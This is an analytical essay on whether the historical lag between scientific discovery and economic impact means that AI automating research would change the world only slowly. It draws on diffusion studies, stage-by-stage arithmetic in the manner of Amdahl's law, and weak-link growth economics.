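# Historical lags from discovery to impact, and whether they would hold if AI also automated engineering and adoption

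## The lag objection to science-automation milestones

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often build the forecast around a milestone, a level of ability that should bring large changes soon after some system reaches it. One common choice is the science-automation milestone, the point at which AI can do most or all of scientific research, from choosing a question to designing the experiment and interpreting the result.

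Critics of science-automation milestones argue that past discoveries often took decades to change how people lived and worked, so a forecaster who knows when AI will automate science still knows little about when the world will change. This is the lag objection. A lag is the time between a discovery or invention and some stated level of use or economic effect. The stated level matters because the same technology can reach its first paying customer quickly but take a very long time to visibly raise national output.

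### Why forecasters watch for automated science

The case for the milestone starts from a shortage of people who can come up with ideas and test them. New technology depends on these people, and their number grows slowly. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, built a forecast around the end of that shortage. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

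Anyone with enough computers can copy such a system and run the copies at different speeds, so the number of researchers no longer depends on births and schooling. The copies can also look for cheaper ways to make more copies. More ideas then lead to more researchers, who have more ideas. Karnofsky argues that today's computers contribute to innovation without closing this loop because people still have to do some of the steps and the human population grows only so fast.

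The milestone is also useful to forecasters, who have argued for years over what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the specific achievement that would trigger it and explain why. Automated research is a good candidate because there is a mechanism by which it could trigger such a change.

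The lag objection challenges the remaining step, from the milestone to change in the world outside the laboratory. Karnofsky describes that step in a companion essay, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, where he writes that "The sooner PASTA might be developed, the sooner the world could change radically".

### The objection and the simplest reply

Set out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

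1. In the past, discoveries took decades to have a large effect on the economy.
2. Discoveries made by AI will follow the same path at roughly the same speed.
3. Therefore the date at which AI automates science does not date the impact.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one of the fullest versions of this objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They direct it at AGI in general, but it applies to automated science with little change. They write that technical advances are necessary but not sufficient for economic impact. People must also develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms, and settle the laws and norms for using the technology. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and they expect the same of AI. They therefore argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments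 no reason to act differently. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan extends the argument to self-improving AI, saying that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

A science-automation milestone is misleading about the timing of impact only if the lag varies a good deal or depends on things the milestone does not measure. A long lag is not enough, because if every discovery took exactly thirty years to matter, a forecaster could date the impact by adding thirty years to the date of automated science. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view of this kind. They write that the long-term implications "are not a property of AGI itself" and that they depend on the complementary actions people take. The objection therefore has a mild form, in which the impact comes late, and a stronger form, in which a forecaster can infer almost nothing about the timing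 from the milestone.

The lag objection is distinct from two others that often accompany it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the production of new findings is not the bottleneck in science, so making findings easier to produce would not speed up science itself very much. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that formal research and development contributes less to economic growth than people assume. Either claim could be true even if lags were very short. Someone who raises only the lag objection accepts that AI will make valuable discoveries but expects their value to take a long time to arrive.

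The simplest reply to the lag objection is that past lags would be a poor guide if AI could take over the work that follows a discovery as well as the science itself. When the lags that historians measured occurred, people did all of that work. Engineers turned the discovery into a product, managers built the plant, officials read the applications, and salespeople called on doubtful customers. These people were scarce and had other things to do. *The real AI deploys itself*, an essay that defends this reply, focuses on that scarcity. It argues that enough expert labour can already ease much of the friction that delays a new technology, and that a sufficiently capable AI would supply that labour in quantity. The essay assumes a system at least as good as the best human scientists, and equally good at selling, consulting and lobbying, which goes well beyond automating research.

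Even on that assumption, the lag would not fall to zero. Some of the delay is compressible time, which shrinks when skilled thinking and coordination become cheap and fast. The rest is a time floor, which remains however much skilled labour is available. Testing directly whether a lamp will burn for a thousand hours takes a thousand hours, even with a million assistants. But the assistants might work out that a lamp run at too high a voltage fails sooner in a predictable way, and so get an answer in days. The time floor therefore depends partly on what research discovers.

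Defenders of the objection have recently moved towards the same question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they complain that people who identify a bottleneck tend to stop there. In their view, if clinical trials hold medicine back more than drug discovery does, the next question is whether the trials can go faster.

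### Six stages, with loops between them

What AI could speed up depends on what happens during a lag. The path from discovery to impact has six stages, and electric lighting shows what each involves.

*Invention* produces the principle and a first working version. For electric lighting, this was a thin filament that glowed inside an evacuated glass bulb without burning up at once. *Engineering* turns this into something that works reliably at an acceptable price. Lighting needed a lamp that lasts, a socket, a switch, a generator, and a circuit in which one lamp can fail while the others stay lit. *Scale-up* turns a prototype or laboratory process into reliable production in volume, as when a factory making thousands of identical bulbs replaces a workshop where skilled glassblowers make them one at a time.

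*Regulation* covers the tests, permits and rules that determine whether a product can be used lawfully. An electric lighting company needs a city's permission to lay cables under the streets, and houses need wiring rules to prevent fires. *Complementary investment* is the equipment, infrastructure, skills and reorganisation that a technology needs before it yields a return. Electric lighting needs power stations, mains, house wiring and electricians who can install it. *Adoption*, the last step, is the decision by a person or organisation to use the technology. A household with working gas lamps has to decide that electric lighting is worth the money and the damage to the plaster. *Diffusion* is the spread of such decisions through an economy, from rich city districts to remote farms.

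*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position at length, divides the path from discovery to impact into broader stages. These are invention, innovation (the development of products), adoption and diffusion, each with its own speed limit. This division is enough to show that a laboratory result is a long way from an economic effect. It is less useful for asking what AI could speed up, because a single stage can include both mental work, such as designing a circuit, and physical work, such as digging a trench for a cable.

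Any such list makes innovation look more orderly than it is. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), Kline and Rosenberg attacked what they called the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing, and no stage leads back to an earlier one. They objected partly to the model's starting point. Most innovation, they argued, begins with a design that draws on existing knowledge, and designers call for new research only when that knowledge runs out. In their clearest example, inventors built the bicycle and generations of makers improved it without an acceptable theory of why it stays up with a rider on it.

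They also complained that the model lacked return paths. In the "chain-linked" model they proposed instead, a central chain still runs from design through production to the market, but users' experience feeds back into the next design, problems at any point can prompt new research, and new instruments help the scientists. Electric lighting followed this pattern, with the engineering coming before the theory. Thomas Edison had little regard for mathematicians but had to pay one to analyse the parallel circuit for his lighting system.

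The loops partly support the lag objection and partly weaken it. If researchers learn what to work on from factories and customers, AI scientists may have to wait for information from outside the laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could learn entirely by playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars took many years because each version had to be tested in slow field trials. But the same loops mean that faster work in the factory or the sales office would send information back to the laboratory sooner. Saving time at one stage can therefore shorten another, so the lag is not simply the sum of six separate waits.

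### Three degrees of automation

"AI automates science" can describe different situations, and the lag objection applies differently to each. In the narrowest, AI does only the research. In a wider one, it also does the engineering, turning a discovery into a finished design with a plan for testing it. In the widest, it also handles production and adoption, so it plans the factory, prepares the permit application, trains the installers and deals with the customers.

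| Stage | Research only | Research and engineering | Research, engineering, production and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI | AI | AI |
| Engineering | People | AI | AI |
| Scale-up | People | People, working from AI designs | AI plans and directs, through robots or hired workers |
| Regulation | People | People | AI prepares the evidence and paperwork; officials decide |
| Complementary investment | People | People | AI plans, trains and manages; owners decide what to fund |
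| Adoption | People | People | AI sells, installs and supports; customers decide |

The comparison with history is close if AI automates only research, because people still do nearly all the work that follows a discovery, as they did in the past. It is much looser if AI also automates production and adoption, and the reply about scarce labour is strongest in that case. Even then, the table leaves some entries to people. An AI can fill in an application overnight, but the official who reads it may have a statutory period to answer, and a household may still prefer gas.

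Forecasters do not always make clear which degree of automation they mean. Karnofsky's examples of what PASTA would do include designing manufacturing processes, which already goes beyond research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings, which keeps rapid invention distinct from rapid production. Some writers define the milestone even more broadly. A critic cannot rebut a forecast about all six stages with evidence about research alone, nor can a forecaster defend a forecast about research alone with evidence about all six.

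### AI as the technology adopted and AI as the worker

People in this debate also confuse two roles that AI can play. It can be the new technology that people are slow to adopt, or it can do work that helps them adopt another technology.

A hospital that buys software to read its scans is adopting AI. It has to check the software's reliability, change staff routines and settle who is liable for mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* is chiefly about cases like this, since it uses "invention" to mean new AI methods and "innovation" to mean products built on those methods. But when a household switches from gas to electric light, the electrical contractor could use AI to draw the wiring plan, obtain the permit, order the parts and answer the owner's worries about fire, without the household having to adopt AI itself.

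People who picture AI as a tool will compare its adoption to that of the electric motor or the personal computer, while those who picture it as a worker will compare it to hiring. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes the second comparison, arguing that AI with truly human-like abilities would enter firms more easily than a new employee does. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Byrnes's post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* attributes the confusion to economics training. It argues that many economists learn one set of intuitions for labour and another for capital, and that neither fits a machine that can do a person's whole job.

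The roles also depend on each other, because AI has to be adopted before it can speed up the adoption of anything else. The science-automation milestone concerns what AI *can* do, and laboratories would still have to put it to use. Similarly, AI can hasten the spread of a better lamp only where someone already uses AI, though it may be enough for the contractor to use it, even if the customer doesn't. Evidence that firms are slow to take up AI therefore bears on the lag objection indirectly. It helps to show where AI will be available to speed up other technologies, but not how much faster they would spread with its help.

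## How long past technologies took

The lag objection's first premise is that discoveries took decades to have a large effect. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this lag, and their averages run from about twenty years to more than forty. Much of the disagreement comes from the different events they use to mark the start and end of the lag.

### From prototype to widespread use

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) looked up how long 13 earlier technologies took to be developed and commercialised, to find out how soon a newly invented low-carbon technology could affect emissions. Four of the 13 generate electricity: nuclear power, wind, solar, and the combined-cycle gas turbine, which uses its own waste heat to drive a second turbine. The other nine are energy-using and consumer products such as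 the car, the cash machine, the mobile phone and the LED lamp.

Gross and colleagues give each technology three dates. Invention is the year when someone first tested a prototype in a laboratory. Market introduction is the year when people could first buy the product, or when the first commercial plant supplied the grid. "Widespread commercialisation" is the year when the number in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its peak. They usually took the second and third dates from one country that adopted early, such as Denmark for wind power. They concede that 20% is a judgement and that 15% or 50% would also be defensible.

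The median time from invention to widespread commercialisation was 32 years across 13 technologies, ranging from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the other nine technologies. Products that replaced something people already owned had a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for entirely new kinds of product. Each of those two groups had only four or five products, so one unusual case could change either median a good deal.

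Gross and colleagues also split the total at market introduction, and the median for each of the two phases was 18 years. These medians add up to 36 years, rather than the 32-year median for the total, because different technologies are in the middle of each ranked list. French nuclear power is in the middle for the first phase, while wind power, solar power and the cathode-ray television tie for the middle of the second at 18 years. The median total belongs to the compact fluorescent light bulb, which took 5 years to reach the market and another 27 to come into widespread use. Means do add up, and the dates in the study give means of about 17 years for the first phase, 19 for the second and 36 for the total.

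If AI made the first phase instantaneous, only the second would remain, and its median is 18 years. Subtracting 18 from 32 would wrongly give 14 years.

### The first foothold in the market

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied a shorter period, the "formative phase", when a technology is already on sale but its design and market are still unsettled. They count the phase from when regular production begins to when 2.5% of potential users have the technology. Across 16 energy technologies, it lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20, and ranged from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine.

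Bento and Wilson also tried other reasonable markers for the start and end. When they used the earliest possible start and the latest possible end for each technology, the average rose from 22 years to 75. The figure for Danish wind power rose from 15 years to 115, because inventors built the first electricity-generating turbines around 1890 but serial production in Denmark began only in 1977.

Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied 30 new products in the United States. On average, the products took 30 years to go from invention to commercialisation, and sales took off 14 years after that.

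### Arrival in a country

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) has the widest coverage. This working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, covers 31 technologies, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to 4G mobile networks, in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 41 years. According to the paper's summary, the lag falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

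"Adoption lag" here means only the time between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its arrival in a particular country. A country's lag for the telephone ends when the first few telephones come into use, even if most households wait another fifty years for one. Fink and colleagues measured intensity of use separately and found that, once a technology arrives, developing economies use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

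Records rarely give a date of arrival, so Fink and colleagues infer it from the way use grew afterwards. The economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Martí Mestieri developed this method. Earlier researchers had usually counted the share of potential users who had adopted a technology, which tends to trace an S-shaped curve over time. That approach treats a firm with one computer the same as a firm with a thousand. Comin and his co-authors look at total quantities instead, such as the number of telephones or the kilowatt-hours of electricity. In simplified form, their curve is:

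*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the quantity in year *t*, *τ* is the year of invention, and *D* is the adoption lag, so the expression in brackets is the number of years the country has had the technology. The term *b*·*t* is a steady growth trend, *c* is how strongly time since arrival affects *y*, and *a* sets the height of the whole curve.

The logarithm lets the method date a technology's arrival because it grows more slowly as time passes. The last term grows by 0.69 times *c* between a technology's fifth and tenth years in a country, but by only 0.10 times *c* between its fiftieth and fifty-fifth. A curve that still bends sharply therefore suggests a recent arrival, and a nearly straight one suggests an early arrival. If a country only uses less of the technology, its curve has the same shape but is lower. The full version also accounts for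 national income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

The method often gives no usable estimate. Fink and colleagues discarded any estimate that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or was too imprecise, which left 57% of their country-technology pairs. For 2G mobile networks, they kept 23 of 110 countries.

The 41-year average also includes the time technologies took to spread from rich countries to poor ones, because nearly three-quarters of the estimates are for developing economies. That wait is only loosely related to the lag objection. To predict when AI's discoveries will first change a leading economy, a forecaster would want a figure for leading economies alone, and Fink and colleagues found that new technologies typically reached those economies decades earlier.

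### From scientific paper to patent and productivity

A lag measured from the prototype leaves out the science behind it. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied that earlier stage by using citations to connect nearly 5 million US patents with 32 million scientific articles, as Madhusoodanan (2017) describes in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away from it, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on.

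An average of about 6 years passed between an article's publication and the application for a patent that cited it directly. Indirect links typically took up to 20 years. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% eventually led to a patent. Jones concluded that discoveries lead to practical use "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". But a patent is an early sign of practical use, and many patented inventions never reach a customer. The 6 years are better seen as coming before most of the lag that Gross and colleagues measured, not as a rival estimate of it.

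Other economists have studied the effect of research on productivity, the amount that an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and other inputs. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, traced what happened after every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US federal agencies. According to a summary from the Dallas Fed, productivity begins to rise clearly about eight years after an increase in non-defence research funding and is still higher after at least 15 years. These periods are counted from the funding increase, so they include the time that scientists spend doing the research. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, estimates that national productivity rises by 0.2% for each 1% added to the government's accumulated stock of research.

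The effect of research begins to show after eight years, and the full effect can take much longer. *R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) tested several assumptions about timing against long-run data for US agriculture. Its preferred model spreads the effect of a year's research over the following 50 years.

### The same technology on different clocks

Several technologies appear in more than one of these studies, so comparing the studies shows how much the lag depends on how it is defined. The figures below are in years. The first column of figures comes from Gross and colleagues, the second from Bento and Wilson, and the third, an average across countries, from Fink and colleagues.

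| Technology | Prototype to 20% of peak use | Serial production to 2.5% of potential users | Invention to arrival in a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69 | 23 | 39 |
| Solar power | 55 | – | 56 |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | 23 |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | – |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | 32 | 20 | – |
| Mobile phone | 29 | 14 | 14 |

The car took either 23 or 69 years to spread, depending on the end point, so accurate figures can support calling it fast or slow. The end point matters as much for research on AI itself. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) tracks papers on topics such as fairness and privacy. These took more than eight years on average to appear in a patent but about one year to appear in a public code repository. Part of that gap comes from the patent office's procedure, which usually takes 24 to 30 months.

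The starting date can matter even more. The 55 years for solar power run from 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell, to 2009, when Germany passed the 20% mark. But scientists had established in the late 1870s that light produces an electric current in selenium, an example of the photovoltaic effect. The lag is about 130 years if counted from then.

Physicists spent part of the time between the 1870s and 1954 working out how semiconductors behave, and AI that automated research would speed up that work. A critic who cites the 130 years against a science-automation milestone is therefore counting research time as delay *after* research, even though the earlier date might seem right for an objection about discoveries.

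Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, would measure the lag from an even later point. His Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* argues that the wait for an invention begins only when it is technically possible and someone would pay for it. Signalling with flags is a simple idea that navies did not adopt until the late 1700s, but sailors could not make out the details of distant flags until ships carried telescopes.

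Brian Potter, another writer on technology, applied a similar test to a long list of inventions, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to judge whether each could have come earlier. Most could not, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). One exception, which Potter mentions in a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. If the maser is unusual, much of the long gap between a scientific principle and a working device was spent waiting for other inventions. With AI, the length of that wait would depend on how quickly AI could supply those other inventions too.

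### Missing failures

Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded in at least some markets, mainly because good data existed for them. Bento and Wilson did much the same and list failed innovations among the subjects that still need study.

Their figures therefore apply to discoveries already known to succeed, and nobody knows in advance whether a new one will. Suppose that alongside the 13 successes there had been 12 comparable inventions that never came into wide use. The median for all 25 would then be 69 years, the time taken by the car, which was the slowest of the 13 successes. Nobody knows the true number of failures. Leaving them out makes the typical discovery look faster than it was, so accounting for them would, if anything, help the critics of science-automation milestones. On the other hand, a few successes can change an economy a great deal, so a forecaster who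 cares about the total effect has less reason to worry about the typical discovery.

### Whether lags are getting shorter

The fall from 50 years to 15 suggests that the old averages are already out of date, although the evidence for recent decades is weaker than it looks. Of the individual technologies for which Fink and colleagues give results, only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, with average lags of 7 years and 2 years. The average of all the estimates for technologies from 1950 onwards is about 17 years, so a figure of 15 fits the whole period since 1950 better than the period since 2000.

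Definitions also help explain why the lags for mobile networks are so short. The lag for solar power starts with a laboratory cell, but the lags for 3G and 4G start with their commercial launches in Japan and Norway, after engineers had finished most of their work. The data also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

Recent technologies also look faster because there has not been time for long lags to appear. The 4G data run from its launch in 2009 to 2023, so they cannot include a lag of more than 14 years. Countries that a technology has not yet reached are left out of the average. The same problem affects a figure from the European Research Council, which funds basic science. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023), a report by the news service Science|Business, gives 3.7 years as the average time between a paper and a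 patent application that cites it. The Council looked at projects funded between 2007 and 2016, and only 40% of them had produced a paper cited in a patent application. Any that do so later will raise the average.

For technologies that were still spreading, Gross and colleagues had to use the latest figure in place of the peak, which makes the 20% mark come earlier than it would with the eventual peak. The LED lamp is an extreme case. It made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that it had not reached widespread use. Their results still give it a time of 24 years, which is its age when the data ended.

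The car shows how much a rising peak can change the measured lag. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and they had passed a fifth of that number in 1954, when they had about 53 million. The same calculation done in 1954 would have used 53 million as the peak. The country had reached a fifth of that, fewer than 11 million, by the early 1920s, so the lag would have come out about thirty years shorter.

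Studies that test whether lags have shortened disagree. Fink and colleagues estimate that the adoption lag shortens by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology appears, or by about two-thirds over a century. In advanced economies, the decline is about 0.7% a year. Bento and Wilson found no clear acceleration in the formative phases of their 16 technologies. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the average time from a scientific publication to a clean-energy patent that draws on it rose from about five years to about eight after the 1980s. Technologies, especially digital ones, probably reach countries faster than they used to, but this doesn't mean that the earlier steps have also sped up.

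### What the durations leave open

The objection's second premise is that discoveries made by AI will take about as long to have an impact as past ones did. To infer this from historical averages, a forecaster has to know what took up the time between discovery and impact, which a list of dates does not show.

Lags can vary with circumstances. Differences between countries alone account for about 28% of the variation in adoption lags that Fink and colleagues measured. The same machine reached some countries decades before others, but those countries differed in income, schooling and government as well as in their supply of skilled workers. Crawford includes total research effort among the things that determine how soon an invention appears, along with market size and the strength of social taboos.

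In wartime, governments put large numbers of experts to work on a few problems, but it is hard to say how much this speeds up new technologies. Bento and Wilson connect the oil-refining method, the jet airliner and nuclear power with the Second World War, and these had formative phases of 4, 7 and 13 years. The war also brought military customers who cared little about price, a greater tolerance of risk, and firms that shared their patents, any of which could also have shortened the phases. For the jet airliner and nuclear power, the phases are counted from 1952 and 1954, so they leave out the wartime work.

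Two technologies with nearly equal lags can also have very different histories. The cathode-ray television took 44 years to come into widespread use in the United States, and the combined-cycle gas turbine took 46 in Britain. For 15 of those 46 years, European rules restricted the use of natural gas to generate electricity, and the turbine came into widespread use just five years after the restriction ended. More engineers might have produced a better turbine in 1980, but power companies would still have had to wait for the rules to change.

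## How one slow stage limits the total speed-up

How much a legal wait like the gas turbine's adds to the total lag depends on how long the other stages take, and we can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

### Adding up the stages

When each stage begins only after the previous one has finished, the new lag is the sum of what is left of each stage:

*new total* = sum over all stages of (*c* / *s* + *f*)

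Here *c* is the stage's compressible time, *s* is how many times faster AI makes that part, and *f* is the time floor. A stage with six compressible years and a two-year floor originally takes eight years. If AI triples the speed of the compressible part, the stage takes 6/3 + 2 = 4 years.

The table below applies the formula to an imaginary technology. Its 36-year total is close to the average in the study by Gross and colleagues, but the split between stages is invented. Each column keeps the changes from the one before, and all figures are in years.

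| Stage | Before AI | Research ten times faster | Engineering too | Half of the remaining stages too | Unlimited speed on the same parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Engineering | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale-up and manufacturing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Regulatory approval | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| Complementary investment and adoption | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
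| **Total** | **36** | **28.8** | **19.8** | **11.7** | **9** |

The lag objection is strongest when AI speeds up only the research. If research goes ten times faster, the technology takes 28.8 years to arrive instead of 36, a saving of one-fifth. Even instant research would only reduce the total to 28 years, because the other stages take that long.

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes what happens when they speed up one part of a program and leave the rest alone. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a similar example. If generating a design takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster, and doing it infinitely fast makes the project 1.25 times faster. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to any number of parts, each with its own speed-up:

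*total speed-up* = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Each *w* is a part's share of the original time. This is another form of the stage-sum formula that treats each time floor as a part with a speed-up of 1.

The objection is much weaker in the later columns, where the lag falls to about a third of its old length and then to a quarter. After a tenfold speed-up, the time floor accounts for 9 of the remaining 11.7 years, so making the compressible parts a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another 2.4 years. It would help more if three-quarters of the time in the last three stages were compressible instead of half, since a tenfold speed-up would then bring the total down to 7.65 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of each stage is compressible more than they need to know exactly how fast the AI is.

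The example is optimistic because it assumes no minimum time for invention or engineering. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that automation can speed up the handling of samples but not the biology itself. If two of the eight years of invention were spent waiting for cells to grow, and only the other six went ten times faster, the total would be 30.6 years instead of 28.8.

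Adding AI workers to a stage also may not speed it up in proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round depends on the last. Extra people help only if they can work on different things at the same time. They can also get in each other's way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule of software management, that adding people to a late project increases the effort spent on communication. Trammell doesn't regard the limit as permanent, since many engineers could test their ideas in parallel once someone had built an accurate simulator of the production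 line.

### Overlapping, repeated and idle time

Real stages often overlap. A company might order factory equipment while regulators are still reading its application. In the imaginary example, running the five years of scale-up alongside the three years of approval would cut the original total from 36 years to 33 without anyone working faster.

Overlap also changes which improvements save time. Faster approval would now save nothing, because the company would still be waiting for the factory. If AI cut the factory's five years to one, the company would then be waiting for approval, so it would save two years instead of four. The total time is now the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, rather than the sum of all the stages. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that overlap can shorten this path even when the total work stays the same.

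Starting early is risky because regulators may ask for a change that makes the new equipment useless. AI could make it cheap to prepare ten designs and throw nine away, but ten factories would be much harder to afford.

Stages can also repeat, and then the time floor counts once for every round. A machine that needs four rounds of year-long field trials has a floor of four years. AI can't lower that floor by speeding up the design work between rounds, but it might halve it by producing a better first design that passes after two.

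For part of a historical lag, nobody may have been working on the idea, which sat in a journal or a drawer. This idle time doesn't fit neatly into either *c* or *f*, because whether it would shrink depends on why nobody was working. In the example, engineers might have worked during only four of the ten engineering years. With research and engineering both ten times faster, the total in the table is 19.8 years. If the six idle years disappeared, the total would be 19.2 years. If they all remained, it would be 25.2.

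AI would help most with ideas that went unused because nobody with the right skills had noticed them or had time for them. A system that reads every paper and has plenty of spare labour could start work on them at once. Spare labour would help less with an idea that needed another invention first, as flag signals needed telescopes, and very little with one that nobody wanted or the law forbade.

### Lag and flow

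The number of discoveries that come into use each year can rise even if no lag gets shorter. *The Novelty Bottleneck* draws a similar contrast between two rules from computing, Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law. Amdahl's law describes how much faster extra processors can finish a fixed task, while Gustafson's law describes how much more they can do in the same time. Laboratory robots often help in the second way. According to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, they speed up work such as drug screening mainly by running many tests in parallel and around the clock, rather than by doing each task faster.

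A constant lag delays the effect of faster discovery without making it smaller. Suppose 100 discoveries come into wide use every year, each after a lag of 30 years. In 2030, AI raises the number of new discoveries to 1,000 a year. The number coming into wide use stays at 100 a year until 2060, when it rises to 1,000.

The effect would come sooner if lags varied, as they do in the historical studies. Suppose a tenth of discoveries take only 5 years to come into use and the rest take 30 or more. Before AI, 10 fast discoveries and 90 slow ones come into use each year. By 2035, 100 fast ones and the same 90 slow ones do, so the yearly total has almost doubled while the typical discovery is still decades from use. A forecaster who adds the average lag to the date of automated science will expect the first large effects too late.

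This assumes that the later stages can handle the extra discoveries. If a regulator can review only 100 applications a year, sending it 1,000 creates a queue, and the lag grows. Discoveries can also compete with each other. For example, a household that has just installed one heating system is unlikely to want a better one the next year.

AI could also increase the flow from discovery to impact without making any discoveries. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* gives the example of electric motors, which did not transform factory production until about fifty years after their invention. Factory owners gained most by putting a small motor on each machine, rather than just replacing one large steam engine with one large motor. This change required no new physics, and it let them rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work instead of lining them up along a shaft.

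In the example with 100 discoveries a year, if adoption took the last ten years of each lag, about 1,000 discoveries would be partway through adoption at any time. If AI cut adoption to one year, nearly all of them would come into use within about a year instead of over ten. The surge would end once the backlog had cleared, unless new discoveries were also arriving faster. People could not predict the surge from a milestone in automating science, because the science would not have changed.

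### Weak links in output

A similar limit applies to how much an economy can produce when AI takes over some of its tasks. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back total output "weak links". Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

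How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels, so extra wheels are useless without more bodies. At one or above, unlimited output from a single group of tasks would make total output unlimited. Between zero and one, each group of tasks limits total output, however much the others produce.

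An elasticity of one half gives the simplest case. Let *Y* be the economy's output, *X* the output of the tasks that AI takes over, and *Z* the output of all the others. The standard formula then becomes:

1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*

The constants *a* and *b* reflect the importance of each group. Multiplying both sides by *Y* gives 1 = *aY*/*X* + *bY*/*Z*. In a competitive economy, the two terms on the right are the groups' shares of total cost. If the first share is *s*, the second is 1 − *s*, so *b*/*Z* = (1 − *s*)/*Y*.

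If AI makes *X* unlimited while *Z* stays the same, *a*/*X* falls to zero, so one divided by the new output equals *b*/*Z*, which is (1 − *s*)/*Y*. Unlimited productivity in a share *s* of the economy therefore multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), from *Y* to *Y*/(1 − *s*). Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling when one part of a process becomes infinitely fast, except that *s* is then a share of time instead of cost.

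Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Unlimited productivity in a third of the economy would raise it by half. For any elasticity *σ* below one, unlimited productivity in a share *s* of the economy multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer an elasticity of 0.3. They treat half of all paid labour as cognitive, and that half makes up about a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity, automating it raises output by less than 20%.

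These results are very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists cannot measure directly for tasks that AI has yet to take over. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, reports Jones's estimate that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that figure for an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double.

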